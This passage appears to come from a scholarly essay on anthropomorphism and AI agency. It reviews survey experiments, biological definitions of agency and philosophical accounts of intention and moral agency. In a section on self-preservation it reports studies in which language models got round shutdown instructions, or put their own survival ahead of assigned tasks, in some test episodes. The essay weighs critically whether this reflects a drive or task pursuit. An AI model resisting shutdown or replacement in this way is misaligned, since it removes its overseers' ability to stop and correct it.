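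In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked 815 American participants questions about AI before and after they read seven or eight pages of articles. Most read articles about either language models or recommendation systems, written in human-like or plain language. For example, the human-like version said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The other 97 participants read unedited articles about the dangers of AI.

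Hou and colleagues compared how well "no effect" and "some effect" fitted the data, a method that can provide evidence that there is no effect, rather than just failing to find one. When they pooled the data for the two technologies, the results favoured no effect of wording on 12 of 13 outcomes and were inconclusive on the other. For language models alone, the results favoured no effect on seven outcomes, were inconclusive on five, and gave weak evidence of an effect on whether people thought AI would teach as well as human teachers. The articles on danger, by contrast, made people markedly more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing.

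Those articles show that the method could detect a change in opinion, but only on two topics. Even warnings of catastrophe did not alter how much responsibility people gave developers, or their overall view of whether AI will replace human workers, so it is not very surprising that changing the verbs didn't either. It is more informative that wording made no apparent difference on the two topics where the articles did change opinions.

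The recommendation articles also provide evidence against a strong effect of wording. The plain version said that companies use these systems to influence what people buy, while the human-like version made the systems the subject of the sentence. Readers of the two versions changed their views of developers' responsibility by about the same amount, although critics often say that human-like language lets companies avoid blame.

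However, Hou and colleagues did not ask about the inferences that concern Fossa, which are that AI systems think, want or understand things. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) asked 470 people about such inferences. Some first watched a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, and the rest watched no video. All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of 40 capacities.

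| Capacities | After the companion video | All other groups |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive, such as remembering | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The effect remained when Chen and colleagues excluded the five capacities mentioned in the companion video, so viewers had inferred more than the video told them. This is roughly what Fossa fears. But viewers seem to have treated "companion" as only a partial fit. They attributed more thought and feeling to models, though still little feeling, and hardly any more bodily capacities.

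The companion video also did not make people trust the models more. Trust in what models write averaged 4.31 after that video and 4.77 after the tool video. In a second study, 604 people answered factual questions with the help of an invented assistant called Theta, which was often wrong. They agreed with Theta 74% to 77% of the time, whichever video they had seen. The only difference in reliance was that when Theta's answer contradicted itself, people who had seen the machine video agreed with it 57% of the time, compared with 62% for all participants. Using Theta seemed to weaken the companion video's effect on how people rated its cognitive capacities.

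Chen and colleagues' videos changed more than wording. The companion video made a claim about language models by presenting them as possible social partners with intentions. It is closer to Hou and colleagues' articles on danger than to their articles with edited verbs. The two studies are compatible if people respond much more to the claims in a text about AI than to its choice of verbs.

Changing the chatbot itself has similarly limited effects. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) found that participants rated the most human-like version of a chatbot 0.39 points more "humanlike" than the least human-like version. Their ratings of its intelligence, competence and consciousness did not differ significantly between the two versions.

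One possible reason for the weak effects of wording is that people see human traits in behaviour without any help from descriptions. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, cite the Heider-Simmel animation, in which viewers saw pursuit, conflict and fear in the movements of triangles and circles. A chatbot's behaviour has far more human-like features than those shapes did. Participants had also probably heard for years that AI "learns", so reading a few more pages may have added little. As Hou and colleagues acknowledge, a one-session experiment cannot measure the effect of years of exposure. So far, the evidence gives little support to the fear that human-like verbs by themselves make people trust machines too much, and more to Fossa's view that presenting a machine as a member of a human category leads people to infer things nobody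 has told them.

### Whether thinking of models as people narrows research

Ibrahim and Cheng focus more on the assumptions behind human-like wording than on the wording itself. They discuss five assumptions, covering stages from training to everyday use, and for each one they describe methods that don't rely on it.

The assumption about training is that human-like ways of handling language work best for models. Models usually read text in pieces about the size of a word or part of one, which makes them sensitive to spelling mistakes and more efficient in some languages than in others. Feeding them raw bytes, the units in which computers store text, may avoid both problems. This is a strange example of treating machines as people, because the usual methods choose the pieces by how often characters occur together, and many of the pieces would mean nothing to a reader. Reasoning is a better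 example. Engineers commonly have models write out their reasoning in words. Hao and colleagues (2025), whom Ibrahim and Cheng cite, had a model feed its internal state straight back in as the next input, with no words in between. (Reasoning in words does have the separate advantage that people can read it.)

Alignment researchers, who try to make models behave as people intend, assume that a model must reason about human values to be safe and helpful. Ibrahim and Cheng suggest borrowing from control theory, which engineers use to keep a system's output within set limits. Their source is a 1978 paper on controlling flexible systems, so their suggestion is an idea that has not been shown to work on language models.

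Their case is more convincing for evaluation, where developers often measure models with exams written for people. McCoy and colleagues (2024) started instead from the fact that language models are trained to predict the next word. They reasoned that a model trained this way should do worse when a task or an answer is rare in its training text, and they found such failures even in o1, an OpenAI model built for reasoning. Someone who thought of the model as a student would have had little reason to look for these failures, since a student who can decode a simple cipher doesn't usually fail because the hidden sentence is an unlikely one.

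People also tend to read human intentions and faults into behaviour that looks human. They say a model "hallucinates" when it makes things up, or call it sycophantic when it flatters the user. Ibrahim and Cheng prefer to treat such behaviour as role play, as Shanahan and colleagues (2023) propose. A researcher who sees a model's apparent deception this way may ask which training texts supplied the role, rather than look for the model's motive. But people role-play too, so this alternative replaces one human concept with a more suitable one.

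The last assumption is that using a language model is like talking to a person. Chat windows encourage this assumption, although the prompts that work best often have a structure that nobody would use in conversation. Ibrahim and Cheng propose guided steps and suggested inputs, so that users don't have to guess what a system can do.

These examples show that alternatives exist, but not that human-like thinking held them back. Most of them came from people in the same field who read the same papers. Showing that research had narrowed would require comparing groups that think of models in more and less human terms, to see which tried a wider range of methods. The result might not support Ibrahim and Cheng's argument. In their own figures, interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, is among the subfields with the most human-like abstracts, yet it also produced one of their examples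 of a non-human-like method, steering a model by changing its internal workings directly.

### Where human concepts have helped

Ibrahim and Cheng want researchers to use both approaches, and they list successes of the human-like one. Prompting models to work through a problem step by step improved their answers to complex problems and led to much of the later work on reasoning. Instruction-tuning, which trains a model on instructions and good responses to them, made models far easier to use. Cheng and colleagues, who worry about human-like language, concede that prompts such as "Imagine you are [a certain kind of person]" improve performance on many tasks. They call this a double bind because the same wording may mislead people.

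A method can work even if the analogy behind it is wrong. An analogy with a careful student led engineers to try step-by-step prompts. But Ibrahim and Cheng cite a 2022 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which worked examples made of random pieces of text helped models as much as written-out reasoning did. If that result holds, some of the benefit of step-by-step prompts may come from steering the model towards a useful part of its training text rather than from anything like thinking a problem through.

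Predictions test a human concept better than useful methods do, because predictions can fail. Smolin and Wilder showed that treating a capable model's answers as signs of a belief predicts its other answers well. Traits of character may allow similar predictions. Developers already train for such traits. Anthropic, for example, has used text in which the model says "I have a deep commitment to being good". Ibrahim and Cheng accept that such methods can efficiently produce the specified behaviour, but warn that other human-like patterns may come with it.

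In 2025, for example, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that training language models to be warm and empathetic made them less reliable and more sycophantic. Ibrahim and Cheng rightly treat this as a drawback of making models human-like, but it also suggests that "warm" is a useful description of what the training changed. Warm people are sometimes too kind to correct a friend's mistake, so someone who thought of warmth as a trait would have had more reason to check for flattery and errors than someone who thought of it as a matter of phrasing. However, this is easier to say after the result than before it, and one trait bringing another with it does not show that models have whole human personalities.

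Concepts from the study of conversation have also helped. Listeners usually go along with what a speaker takes for granted, which linguists call accommodation. In 2026, Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky used this idea to explain why language models fail to challenge harmful beliefs. According to Ibrahim and Cheng, this line of work connects sycophancy with other failures that had looked separate. They present it as a way to study what models write "as language", without attributing further human traits to them. Although the concept comes from human conversation, it is useful here because it describes how speakers respond to each other, not how they feel.

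Thinking of a model as a person with a certain character gives a reason to expect flattery from a warm model, and thinking of it as a program that predicts text gives a reason to expect mistakes when the correct answer is a rare one. Researchers have found both. To test the two descriptions directly, researchers could ask one group to think of a model as a person and another to think of it as a text predictor, have both forecast what it will do in new situations, and compare how often each group was right on different kinds of question.

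## Agency as organisms have it: self-maintenance and goals of one's own

Some biologists and philosophers call a bacterium an agent but would not call a thermostat one, because the bacterium keeps itself in existence by what it does. Some things are therefore good or bad for it regardless of what anyone wants from it. Agency in this sense doesn't require intentions, which a bacterium lacks.

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, turned this idea into a definition. They compared earlier definitions, including those by Maes and by Franklin and Graesser, and found that they shared the idea of an agent as a system that does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in an environment. They then worked out what each part of that description requires.

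To be an agent in this sense, a system must mark itself off from its surroundings, a condition called individuality. A desk, a lamp and a pen form a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. If every system needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer would need a second observer, and so on without end, so at least some systems must draw their own boundaries.

The system must also be an active source of its interactions. This condition, interactional asymmetry, was harder to pin down. If the source is whatever supplies the energy, a gliding bird does hardly anything, because the wind does most of the work. Statistical measures of influence have trouble too, since someone who dives off a cliff moves through the air much like someone who falls off it. But the diver brought about the change from standing on rock to dropping through air. Barandiaran and colleagues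 express this in three lines:

d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)

Δ*p* = *H*(*S*) during a period *T*, where *p* belongs to *Q*

Here *S* is the state of the system and *E* the state of its environment. In the first two lines, each affects how the other changes, under a set of conditions *Q*. In the third, the system also temporarily alters some of those conditions, *p*, but the environment usually doesn't.

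Finally, the interaction must be able to succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system's own organisation, a condition they call normativity. A planet's motion is not an action, because the planet cannot fail to follow the law of gravity. A person with Parkinson's disease produces her own tremors, but they are not actions either, because they don't succeed or fail by any norm of hers. A kitten warmed by its mother gets what it needs, but the mother is the one acting.

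### A bacterium in sugar

In a bacterium, one organisation meets all three conditions. The bacterium's metabolism turns sugar into energy and new parts, including the enzymes that run the metabolism and the membrane that holds them together. Each process would run down without the others. This mutual dependence makes the bacterium an individual and creates the norm. Sugar is good for the bacterium because the processes stop without it, and a chemical that dissolves the membrane is bad because it stops them too.

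The swimming of *E. coli* provides the asymmetry. The bacterium swims more or less straight for a moment, tumbles, and sets off again in a random direction. When the sugar around it has been increasing, it tumbles less often, so over time it drifts towards the sugar. In the equations, *p* would be how often it tumbles. The bacterium registers only a single quantity that rises and falls and, as Barandiaran and colleagues point out, has no access to its own position.

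Their full definition says that an agent is a self-sustaining network of processes that adjusts its interactions with its environment in ways that help sustain the network. Being alive and having to regulate these interactions is enough for agency, but they do not think life is necessary, since habits might also form a self-sustaining network. The bacterium in their example swims in a way that depends on its metabolism, but they are unsure how to classify a reflex, which serves the organism but may work independently of the rest of it.

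López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, find this approach too permissive because flames, hurricanes and thermostats also return to a steady state. This criticism fits looser definitions better, because a thermostat doesn't make its own parts, and a flame keeps itself going but doesn't adjust its behaviour to find fuel. López-Díaz and Gershenson reserve "agency" for self-maintaining systems that also anticipate possible futures and change what they do accordingly.

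### Why Jaeger denies that algorithms act

In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) uses the same biology to argue that "AI agent" is a misnomer. A cell's metabolism makes proteins and fats. The proteins fold into working shapes only in the right chemical surroundings, and a membrane built from the cell's own products maintains those surroundings by controlling what enters and leaves. Engineers keep programs as separate as possible from the computers that run them, so that one computer can run many programs. A cell has no such separation, because reading its genes produces the machinery that reads them.

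Jaeger infers that an organism's primary goal is to stay alive, and that "nobody told it to do so". An algorithm gets its instructions, objectives and data from people, so in his view it either acts on behalf of a real agent or does not act at all. He grants that a program could simulate self-production, but says no current AI system works that way, and he doubts that a simulation would be alive.

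Dependence on outside help cannot be the whole difference between organisms and artificial agents. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, observes that no known organism builds itself from nothing. People need certain amino acids from food, and a virus relies on its host's machinery to copy itself. But a cell uses what it takes in to make more of itself, whereas a coding agent uses electricity to make text and needs someone else to replace its processor when it fails.

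### The three conditions and the coding agent

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) applied the 2009 conditions to language models. They find it hard to say what the individual would be, since the candidates include the input text, the trained network and the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is processing. The coding agent contains a small loop, since each output joins the history that shapes the next one. But when the loop stops, the model, the harness and the stored history stay intact, and each can sit on a disk for a year and then work as before. Hintze notes that language models already help write the code and data used to build language models, which is a first step towards making their own components, though for now people and companies decide what to do with that help.

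Barandiaran and Almendros give a mixed verdict on asymmetry. A bare language model only reacts to a prompt. Memory, tools and the ability to plan can make it less purely reactive, because its output then changes the situation it next responds to. A coding agent, for example, edits files and then reads them again. It still does nothing until it receives a message, whereas organisms are never idle in this way. Potter and Mitchell's *Naturalising Agent Causation* (2022) treats activity from within as one of eight dimensions on which organisms vary, and cites brain scans in which a task typically accounts for activity equal to only 1–2% of the background level. However, engineers can easily make a program start itself on a timer, so waiting for a message is a weak reason to deny that a program is an agent.

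The coding agent clearly fails the normativity condition. The tests it can fail come from the user or the project, and its continued operation doesn't depend on the results. Barandiaran and Almendros add that language models never "realize" their mistakes unless someone prompts them. That describes a simple chatbot better than a coding agent, which gets error messages from its tools and changes its approach without a prompt from the user. Their main point still holds, because an agent can respond to an error without having anything to lose by it.

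In López-Díaz and Gershenson's account of organisms, anticipation develops in a system that already maintains itself. A coding agent, by contrast, can write a plan, predict which change will break a test and work around the problem without maintaining itself.

### An automaton that converses

Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that language models are not autonomous agents, but they think it would be a mistake to stop there, so they propose the term "language automaton". An automaton carries out long sequences of operations without supervision but does not set its own norms. A language automaton works in language and can hold a conversation, so they also call it a "library-that-talks". In their terms, a machine performs an operation, a person performs an action, and "task" covers both, so translating a file is a task whether Claude or a programmer does it.

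They attribute the output's purposeful appearance to the model's training. The structure of the training text reflects the purposes of the people who wrote it, and further training keeps the output within limits that people find sensible. In their view, the model itself does not care about reaching a goal.

Barandiaran and Almendros also propose the term "midtended" agency for cases where a user's intention takes shape somewhere between her and a program. A notebook extends a writer's memory, but she supplies the intentions. A program that completes her sentences as she types can offer the phrase she was about to choose, or one she then adopts as her own. It may be hard afterwards to say which ideas were hers. The term suits autocompletion much better than Sumner's 64 instances, which worked through whole files while he supervised. Barandiaran and Almendros describe that kind of help as assistance,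 closer to what a person gets from other people.

They hold that life is not strictly necessary for agency, so they do not rule out a genuinely digital form of it in the future. They also accept that language models with the right extensions may already count as "autonomous agents", if the term just means automatic systems that perform a series of tasks efficiently.

### Denying too much and importing too much

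Someone who accepts the biological definition may conclude that a machine without agency cannot do what agents do. Jaeger comes close to this conclusion. He lists seven features of general intelligence and says that algorithms can handle only reasoning, problem solving and some learning, not common-sense knowledge or ambiguous situations. Yet Barandiaran and Almendros, who share most of his views on biology, report that language models have passed several tests designed to require common sense, including Winograd schemas, which require working out what a pronoun refers to. Whether a system makes its own parts was therefore a poor guide to whether it could pass these tests.

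Jaeger also recommends replacing "AI agent" with "algorithm". A payroll program and a coding agent both run algorithms, but only the coding agent may respond to a blocked command by trying a different one. Anyone deciding what permissions to give a program needs to know about that difference. Barandiaran and Almendros make a related criticism of dismissive accounts, which they say treat the risks as products of hype that will fade once people see the machine as stupid.

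The opposite mistake is to grant that an artificial system is an agent and then assume it has the other traits of organisms. A coding agent does not get hungry between requests, and a model's file does not age. The file may become outdated as the world changes, but an exact copy made in ten years will behave as the original did.

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) tried to give artificial agents a need to sustain themselves. They class Codex and similar systems as sophisticated automation, because people set the tasks and judge the results. They built six agents around language models and gave them a budget as a kind of metabolism. Every call to the model cost money, and an agent that ran out counted as dead. With a starting balance of $600, none earned enough to keep going, so the researchers added an allowance of $15 a day. After almost three months, one agent sold a book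 of its essays for $5.

The agents became much more active on their own initiative after the researchers removed an instruction against self-preservation and described them as artificial life. Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate what emerged from what the new description prompted, and they do not claim to have created life or full autonomy. The agents' "hunger" was an accounting rule that people wrote and then suspended when the money ran out. The experiment also found that the models were good at solving problems people gave them but much weaker at finding and solving the problems that would have kept them going, which one would not expect from the comparison with animals.

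An earlier paper by two of the same researchers, *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), goes further. In its experiments, language models acted in a simulated world with scarce resources, and some put their own survival before an assigned task. The paper calls this a sign of "emergent survival instincts" and suggests that sufficiently autonomous agents may operate as "quasi-biological entities". The behaviour matters for safety whatever its cause, but the word "instinct" implies a particular cause.

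### Two kinds of self-preservation

Animals have a drive to survive because those that avoided death left more offspring. The drive operates whatever else the animal is doing. A system can also keep itself running as a means to something else. A coding agent with 500 files to translate will not finish if someone stops it at the 300th, so it has a reason to avoid being stopped even if it places no value on its own existence.

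Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the general argument that agents with any of a wide range of goals will probably try to stay switched on, because staying on makes success more likely. He objects that an agent can have several goals, and respect for people's wishes may be one of them. Staying on might then serve the task but not the agent's goals as a whole.

The two kinds of self-preservation should lead to different behaviour. If an agent keeps running only for the sake of its task, it should stop readily once the task is done or a better system can take over. An animal with a drive to survive would still try to stay alive even if a better replacement were available.

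Thorstad describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models got round the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. Telling them to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models stopped resisting when the instructions explained how to shut down, and also when the models learned that they would be wiped out and replaced by a more capable system. If the models had a survival drive, that news should have made them resist harder. Their behaviour is what one would expect if they were trying to finish a task and had been unsure which instruction took priority.

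*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a larger set of tests, put 15 models through 142 scenarios in which a simulated person leaves an agent to decide something about itself, such as whether to accept shutdown or hand its work to a replacement. The researchers count any action that prevents, delays or reverses such an outcome as self-preservation, whatever the motive, and say the incentive comes from the agent's objective, "not from a survival instinct". Self-preservation occurred in 26.4% of episodes overall, from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Agents cited their own fate in some cases and the task in others. When the agent faced restriction instead of deletion, the share of episodes in which self-preservation blocked the intended outcome fell from 24% to 12%. The researchers lowered eight pressures one at a time, and this was the only change that made agents cite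 their own fate less often.

This looks more like concern for one's own existence. But deletion also ends work on a task more completely than restriction does, and Zhang and colleagues warn that a model's stated reasons may not be what drives its actions. A model may also play a character who fears death, because it was trained on human writing about many such characters. Zhang and colleagues point out that playing this role can cause real harm once the model has tools. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two earlier studies and concludes that the evidence cannot yet distinguish self-preservation as a means to a goal from simpler patterns triggered by the design of the scenarios.

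An evolved drive is the least likely explanation for current models, because evolution requires copies that vary, pass on their variations and survive at different rates. Copying a model's file produces no variation. Hintze got very small language models to reproduce with errors that their offspring inherited, and selection improved them. Such a lineage might in principle evolve a tendency to persist, but he judges it still infeasible for a large model to reproduce by teaching its offspring.

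### Whether an agent has to maintain itself

Self-maintenance may explain how agency arose without being part of what agency is. Feathers probably kept animals warm before any of them flew, but feathers can help with flight without keeping anything warm. Hintze discusses a 2023 argument by De Collibus that organisms evolved intelligence as a tool for staying alive, so a language model's fluency is no evidence that it is alive. By the same reasoning, the fact that a model isn't alive is little evidence about what it can do.

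People can also act against their own survival. Someone on a hunger strike is plainly acting, even though she is harming the body whose upkeep is supposed to make her an agent. Jaeger treats such cases as exceptions. He says that animals that sacrifice themselves usually benefit their relatives, and that people need considerable effort to overcome the instinct to survive. This explains why the exceptions are rare, but even rare exceptions count against a definition. Barandiaran and Almendros have a better answer, because they allow a person's habits, plans and commitments to form a self-sustaining identity of their own. The striker may be preserving that identity while harming her body. On this account, though, self-maintenance no longer has much to do with metabolism, and it is harder to rule out in advance that a program could have it.

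Defenders of the biological view reply that without self-maintenance, a system's goals belong to someone else. López-Díaz and Gershenson contrast an organism with a hammer or a thermostat, whose function comes from a user or designer. The contrast depends on who is affected now by what the system does. A bacterium that swims the wrong way may starve, but if the coding agent leaves a bug in a program, the user has a problem and the agent is no worse off. History alone cannot support the contrast, because natural selection gave the bacterium its attraction to sugar much as training gave the model its tendencies.

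That difference is real, but a goal can "belong" to an agent either because it steers the agent's behaviour or because the agent gains or loses by it. A programmer who doesn't care about a product can still be the one writing its code. One could reply that she took the job for reasons of her own, such as paying the rent, whereas the coding agent has no such reasons. On present evidence that seems right, and it means the coding agent has no stake in its work, which is a good reason not to describe success as good for it. But the goal still steers what the agent does, so someone who wants to predict its next command needs to know the goal.

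## Agency as persons have it: intentions, reasons and thresholds

A bacterium swims towards sugar without intending to. Philosophers of action have mostly started from adult human beings, who usually intend what they do, though not when a leg jerks because a doctor taps the knee.

### Intentional under a description

Anscombe (1957) argued in *Intention* that someone acts intentionally if it makes sense to ask her "Why are you doing that?" and expect a reason. She can reject the question by saying that she didn't know she was doing it or that the movement was involuntary, but "For no particular reason" counts as an answer.

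The same movements can have many true descriptions. In Anscombe's best-known example, a man is moving his arm up and down, pumping water, refilling a house's supply and, because someone has contaminated the source, poisoning the people who live there. If he doesn't know about the poison, he is intentionally refilling the supply and unintentionally poisoning the household with the same movements. *Anscombe's Intention*, a teaching page from God and the Good Life at the University of Notre Dame, connects this with blame. Before we hold someone responsible for breaking a window, we ask whether he knew, or should have known, that "breaking a window" was a true description of what he was doing when he threw the ball.

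Davidson used the same idea to define action in general. An event is an action if it is intentional under at least one description. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, you turn on a light and so alert a burglar. Alerting the burglar is something you do, even though you didn't intend it. Davidson also held that reasons are causes. Your desire for light and your belief that the switch would provide it together caused your hand to move. Anscombe denied that motives are causes, so the standard theory, which includes Davidson's causal claim, is closer to his view than to hers.

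For a movement to be an action, the person's reasons must cause it in the right way, and philosophers have found it hard to say what that way is. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement they gave him a reason to make, but the movement wasn't an action.

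Much of this carries over to the coding agent. Suppose it deletes a folder of old logs to free space, and the folder also held the only record of last year's payments. Its user may say that it meant to free space but not to destroy the record. This description is useful because it implies that the agent would probably have kept the folder if the text it was working from had mentioned the payments.

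Anscombe's question "Why?" fits artificial agents less well. She thought that people know what they are doing without observing themselves. A coding agent will explain why it deleted a folder, but only by reading the transcript, which a different model could do just as well. People also make up reasons afterwards, but they don't normally need a transcript to know what they are doing.

Anscombe also compared a man's shopping list with a list that a detective makes while following him round the shop. If the man buys margarine when butter is on his list, he has made a mistake in his shopping, but if the detective has written down butter, the mistake is in the detective's list. A coding agent's written plan works like the shopper's list, because the agent can check its work against the plan and add whatever is missing. Its explanations afterwards are more like the detective's list, because they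 are wrong if they don't match what the agent did.

### Acting, acting for reasons and answering for it

In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, Himma distinguishes agents, rational agents and moral agents. A dog that takes a sausage from the table is an agent because it acts, whereas a tree that grows leaves does not act. A person is also a rational agent because she can deliberate, for example by weighing her hunger against the fact that the sausage belongs to someone else. She is a moral agent if she is accountable for what she does. Himma says this requires her to choose freely and know right from wrong, which includes recognizing which moral rules apply to her situation.

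The standard theory has trouble counting a dog as an agent, because it explains action by beliefs and desires, and Davidson thought that only creatures with language have those. Himma evidently disagrees with Davidson.

### Himma, Brey and Véliz

Symons and Abumusab use the name "threshold account" for any view on which a thing must meet a fixed set of conditions to be an agent, with no lesser degrees of agency below them. Himma's published argument, which they quote, is a clear example:

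1. An agent is something that can have states such as beliefs, desires and intentions that directly cause what it does.
2. Having such states seems to presuppose consciousness.
3. So only something that can be conscious can be an agent.

On this view, agency itself requires consciousness, so a machine without it isn't an agent even in the sense that a dog is. Himma also requires consciousness for moral agency, because praise and punishment make sense only for beings that can feel things like pride and shame. The second premise is the weak point, because anyone who accepts Dennett's account of belief will reject it. Smolin and Wilder could predict the answers of language models from a single degree of belief, but this was not evidence for or against the models being conscious.

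Philip Brey's argument, as Symons and Abumusab report it, depends more on rationality. He holds that actions are intentional and rest on rational thought and self-interested judgement. Moral agency is a special kind of agency, so anything that cannot act in this sense cannot be a moral agent. Artefacts cannot, because they lack consciousness or higher mental states, such as intentions and the ability to plan. As worded, this argument might allow a machine that really formed intentions and plans to qualify even if it felt nothing.

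Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues only about moral agency. The title refers to an imaginary creature that behaves exactly as a person does but experiences nothing. Her argument can be set out in four steps:

1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons and answer for what it does.
2. To act for moral reasons, a being must value something, and only a being that can feel pleasure and pain can value anything.
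3. Algorithms feel nothing.
4. So algorithms are not moral agents.

She imagines a robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping. She says the person's aching arms are an instruction to the robot rather than a reason, because it has no idea what aching arms feel like and no wish to relieve them. In her view, feeling is necessary for moral agency but not sufficient. She doubts that psychopaths are full moral agents, even though they feel pleasure and pain, because they lack emotions such as guilt. For agency in general, she requires only that an agent be a source of action. Symons and Abumusab complain that she confuses moral agency with agency in general, sometimes requiring consciousness for agency of any kind.

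To support her view, Véliz says that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only program it. This was a fair description of most software in 2021. But if a user now tells a coding agent that a library has a security flaw, the agent will often choose another. Véliz could reply that the warning is just one more instruction, since nothing matters to the agent. The failure of persuasion would then no longer be evidence for her conclusion, which would rest entirely on the premise about feeling.

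Her doctoral student Semler (2025) rejects that premise, arguing in *On Artificial Moral Agency* that a moral agent need not be conscious. According to MINT Lab's *Moral Agency Without Consciousness*, a summary of one part of that work, the core capacities are action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding, and something could have all four without experiencing anything. Semler still concludes that existing AI systems are not agents, because they lack mental states even on views like Dennett's. Smolin and Wilder's later results weaken the claim that the most capable models lack beliefs, but Smolin and Wilder did not test for intentions.

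### Infants, animals and two cars

Symons and Abumusab ask how a threshold account would classify dolphins, bonobos and human infants. A chimpanzee or a small child may grab a toy because it wants to play, while understanding little of what will follow. The grab is intentional, so a definition that requires rational thought excludes something nearly everyone recognises as an action.

This counts against Brey more than against Himma, who already accepts that dogs are agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how a follower of Davidson could respond. The standard theory may be an account of intentional agency, one important kind, rather than of agency as such, which would leave room for simpler kinds in simpler creatures.

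Symons and Abumusab's practical objection is harder to answer. When a machine is involved in an accident, someone has to work out what the machine contributed, and being told that it wasn't an agent doesn't help them do that.

Symons and Abumusab take anti-lock brakes as one example. Sensors send the speed of each wheel to a control module. When a wheel is about to lock, the module signals a hydraulic device, which rapidly and repeatedly releases and reapplies the brake pressure so that the driver can still steer. The driver has only pressed a pedal and cannot notice the separate adjustments, let alone choose them, so Symons and Abumusab infer that she is not morally responsible for them. They also say that the brakes extend her agency and have a capacity that exceeds it.

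They are right about her responsibility, but speed alone doesn't make something an agent. An airbag also inflates before the driver can notice, and engineers can say exactly what it contributed to an accident without calling it an agent.

The other example is a Tesla that crashes while driving itself. Investigators who assume the driver was the only agent will focus on what she did or failed to do. Symons and Abumusab want them also to ask which decisions the software made and why. They think nobody can divide the blame fairly between the driver and the developers without knowing the car's part in the crash, though they don't suggest blaming the car itself.

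The car's part also varies with the setting. Such a system may keep its distance very well on a motorway but do much worse in a crowded street when an ambulance comes up behind. Pedestrians in Lisbon might expect a car to drive partly onto the pavement to let the ambulance through, while the same manoeuvre could alarm pedestrians in San Francisco. A driver who trusted the system on the motorway would therefore have a better excuse than one who trusted it in the street.

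However, an investigator who thinks that machines never act can ask all these questions too. She can write that the software failed to detect a lorry, that it gave no warning, and that the driver had one second to take over. She needs detailed terms for control, but she doesn't have to call them terms for agency. The crash is a problem for people who say "it's only a tool" and leave it unexplained, but a defender of thresholds can explain it in this way.

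### The reverse mistake

Symons and Abumusab see a counterpart to philosophers who dismiss machine agency in technologists who make human action look no different from what machines do. Their example is Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote on Twitter in December 2022, "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". If people do nothing that a language model doesn't do, there is no puzzle about whether the model acts, because it lacks nothing that human action involves.

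This would also make the crash harder to judge. A driver who presses the accelerator on purpose may move the car in exactly the same way as one whose foot slips onto it. Someone who describes only their behaviour cannot explain why people would be furious with the first driver and sorry for the second.

But a joke on Twitter is weak evidence about a whole profession. Poole and Mackworth's definition, which counts both thermostats and humans as agents, leaves out the difference between acting and behaving but doesn't deny it. It would be a mistake to conclude that because both are agents, human agency involves nothing beyond what the definition mentions.

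### Wong on architecture and behaviour

Wong (2025) argues in *Interrogating artificial agency* that, with an infant, an insect or a computer program, philosophers should ask whether it is the kind of thing that can act before they ask whether a given bit of its behaviour was an action or a mere happening. They usually start with the second question, which is reasonable for healthy adults because nobody doubts that they can act.

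Wong describes two ways to find out whether something is an agent. A researcher can work like a physiologist, studying the internal features that enable clear cases of agents to act and looking for something similar in the doubtful case. Or she can work like a field biologist who meets an unknown species and has only its behaviour to go on. The Turing test and Dennett's intentional stance both take this behavioural approach. Davidson's theory fits the physiologist's approach because it requires a faculty of reason.

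Looking inside a system encourages prejudice in favour of familiar designs, although nobody has shown that other designs cannot support agency. Looking only at behaviour leads people to attribute agency too readily, as viewers did with Heider and Simmel's moving triangles. Wong therefore wants both kinds of evidence, and thinks we would stop calling a system an agent, even if it behaved just like one, if we found nothing inside it that could plausibly support agency.

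Anti-lock brakes show why it helps to keep evidence about behaviour separate from evidence about internal organisation. Judged by behaviour alone, they resemble a driver with very quick feet. Internally, one subsystem of the car responds to wheel speed in a fixed way. Physiologists distinguish flexible, goal-directed action by a whole organism from inflexible reflexes, and by that standard the brakes are much closer to a reflex. The coding agent is a less obvious case. It responds flexibly to obstacles, but the model and harness that produce this flexibility are not arranged like anything in an animal.

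Wong's own example is ChatGPT. In a 2024 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, which Wong cites, people who talked to GPT-4 judged it to be human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for real humans. GPT-4's architecture also offered some support for agency, because its makers had trained it partly by reinforcement learning. This method adjusts a system to produce outputs that earn more reward, which may give the system goals of its own in some sense.

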